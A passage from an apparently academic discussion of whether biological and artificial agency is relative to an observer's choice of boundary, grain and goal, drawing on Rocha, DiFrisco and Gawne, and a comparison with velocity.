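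Requiring self-maintenance also leaves the observer some choices. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might formalise it by letting the good set contain all the states in which the system still exists. The observer would then have to decide when a system has stopped existing. For the synthetic cell that cannot replace its ribosomes, the answer could be different after one division than after ten. The requirement still greatly reduces the observer's freedom, because it rules out the rock, the doorstop and the thermostat, which do not rebuild themselves.

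Ohmura and colleagues also object to interpretations that vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. They look for a mechanism inside the system that initiates its actions, and explicitly set aside the question of how a system determines its own boundary. But identifying a mechanism as inside a system requires first drawing the system's boundary, so their approach doesn't answer the part of the argument about boundaries.

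### Boundaries inside a tightly coupled whole

Rocha (1999) argues in *Syntactic Autonomy* that the boundary between a system and its environment is largely arbitrary if the system's next state depends only on its present state and what is acting on it. The behaviour of such a system results as much from the laws of the environment as from the system's own rules. Rocha says that these systems are agents only in a weak sense, and might be more accurately described as parts of one large dynamical system.

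Rocha's solution is to require that an agent in the strong sense have symbolic memory, as cells do in DNA. The sequence of bases in DNA has little effect on how the molecule behaves chemically, so almost any sequence is possible. The sequence affects the organism only when the cell's machinery translates it into a protein according to the genetic code. The cell can therefore keep a description of a protein unchanged while everything around it changes, and use it when needed. Because each cell contains the machinery for reading the code, Rocha regards the code as something the organism has independently of its surroundings.

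One objection is that the memory is only complicated dynamics and the symbols exist only in our description. Rocha answers that the same reasoning would also eliminate self-organisation, which is a pattern at a higher level than the rules that produce it. Ignoring the symbolic level would also hide a real difference, because an organism that builds from a description can copy itself without taking itself apart.

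This is a good reason to treat the genetic code as real, but the code does not define the boundary of an individual. All known organisms share almost the same code, so it distinguishes living things from everything else but not from each other. Rocha also accepts that DNA is inert only relative to the timescale of the organism's interactions, so the argument still depends on choosing a timescale, which is one of the choices that appealing to symbols was supposed to avoid.

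The argument also overstates how arbitrary boundaries are without symbols. In the earlier example of two bits that swap values at each step, neither bit predicts its own future, but together they predict it completely. Such tight coupling is a reason to draw a boundary around both bits rather than between them. The choice is arbitrary only when the relevant measures favour no boundary over another. This happens in the four-bit system, where the result of the search depended on where it started, but it has to be shown case by case.

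### Whether agency adds anything to mechanism

All these replies rely on the assumption that the concept of agency is worth keeping. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, deny this for organisms in general. They reject the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that feedback mechanisms at several scales, shaped by selection, explain the same phenomena better, and that the agency perspective has not been shown to be useful to experimental research.

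DiFrisco and Gawne begin their case against relativity with the fact that many goals fit the same behaviour, which also supports relativity. For example, multicellular organisms reliably end up dead from many different starting points, but nobody thinks that death is their goal. Abel and colleagues respond to this ambiguity by making goals relative to a frame, whereas DiFrisco and Gawne allow only two kinds of goal: adaptations, which past selection explains, and the mental representations of animals with complex nervous systems.

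DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the word "choice" adds nothing to the explanation of how *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose when glucose runs low and lactose is available. Two regulatory proteins detect the sugars and control the relevant genes, and a dynamical model with two stable states describes the switch. They add that the word would apply equally to Bénard cells, which can also switch between stable patterns. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco says that agency is a psychological concept and that using it risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life.

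Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, give a more favourable assessment, pointing out that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. Orseau's group measured the same advantage with the triangle. This advantage justifies using the concept but does not show that agency is a further cause. Brevity alone also fails to meet either of the requirements that Fulda (2025) proposes for a scientific account in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, which are that agency must have a place among the causes of what happens and that explanations must be unable to do without it.

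Most definitions in this literature withstand the criticism because they do not use agency to explain behaviour. Semantic information, for example, measures how much an organism's survival depends on what it knows, and ordinary mechanisms can fully explain that dependence. DiFrisco and Gawne would reply that such a measure need not be called "agency". That seems right for a single measure. The name is useful only if several measures identify the same systems, which researchers could test.

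### The comparison with velocity

Agency could be relative without being a matter of opinion, just as velocity is. If a passenger walks forward at 2 metres per second in a train travelling at 30, they are moving at 2 metres per second relative to the train and 32 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct regardless of what anyone thinks.

The comparison with velocity holds in two respects. "This system is an agent" is incomplete until someone specifies a boundary and a grain, just as a velocity is incomplete without a frame of reference. Once those choices are fixed, everyone should get the same answer. For example, anyone who accepts the set-up of the food-seeking agent will calculate 1.37 bits of semantic information. Virgo and colleagues similarly hold that interpreting a system as an agent is optional, but that the patterns in its dynamics that allow this interpretation are real.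 The probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate fits the comparison less well. Two observers could agree on the boundary, the grain and every move of the triangle, and still calculate different probabilities because only one of them had considered that the triangle might switch goals.

The comparison fails when we try to convert between frames. If one frame moves at velocity u relative to another, a velocity v in the second becomes

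v' = v − u

in the first (at speeds far below that of light). Nothing else about the moving object matters. There is no such rule for agency, and for some measures there cannot be one. Take three systems with two bits, a and b, beside an environment E that is a fresh coin toss. The table gives A and nC, the measures of autonomy and non-closure, at two grains.

| System | Both bits | a alone |
|---|---|---|
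| a keeps its value, b copies E | A = 1, nC = 1 | A = 1, nC = 0 |
| a copies E, b keeps its value | A = 1, nC = 1 | A = 0, nC = 1 |
| Both keep their values | A = 2, nC = 0 | A = 1, nC = 0 |

The first two systems have the same values at the fine grain but different values at the coarse one, while the first and third match at the coarse grain but differ at the fine one. So even someone who knows both grains can't convert the results at either grain into results at the other, and has to recalculate them from the detailed probabilities.

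Some limited rules exist, such as the one for when an agent in a Cartesian frame keeps control of a property after coarsening. A general rule would first need a definition of reference frames, which Abel and colleagues have not yet given.

Changing the environment also differs from changing the frame, because it can affect the system itself. A bacterium moved into silt gets stuck, but nothing happens to the passenger when we measure their velocity from the platform instead of from the train. Relativity to an environment is therefore more like the earlier example of weight on the Moon. Velocity is a better comparison for boundaries and grains, which we can change without touching the system. Even that comparison is imperfect, because some grains leak more than others, whereas all frames in uniform motion work equally well for the laws of mechanics.

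Mechanics has nothing that corresponds to a standard for what counts as a goal. For example, nothing about the broken thermostat or its room determines whether the thermostat's goal is real. Horibe and Suzuki's distinction between a system's own dynamics and an observer's model is one way to try to take this decision away from the observer.

Mechanics also has facts that are the same in every frame, such as whether two trains collide. The equivalent for agency would be a system that counts as an agent whatever boundary, grain and goal one chooses. Virgo and colleagues suggest studying every possible division into agent and environment, every possible goal and every valid way of achieving it, or else scoring the options numerically. A complete survey would include the trivial interpretation of the doorstop and interpretations of a bacterium that put half the cell in the environment. To find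 anything that stayed the same, one would first have to exclude the bad options, which requires a principle for choosing frames that we still lack.
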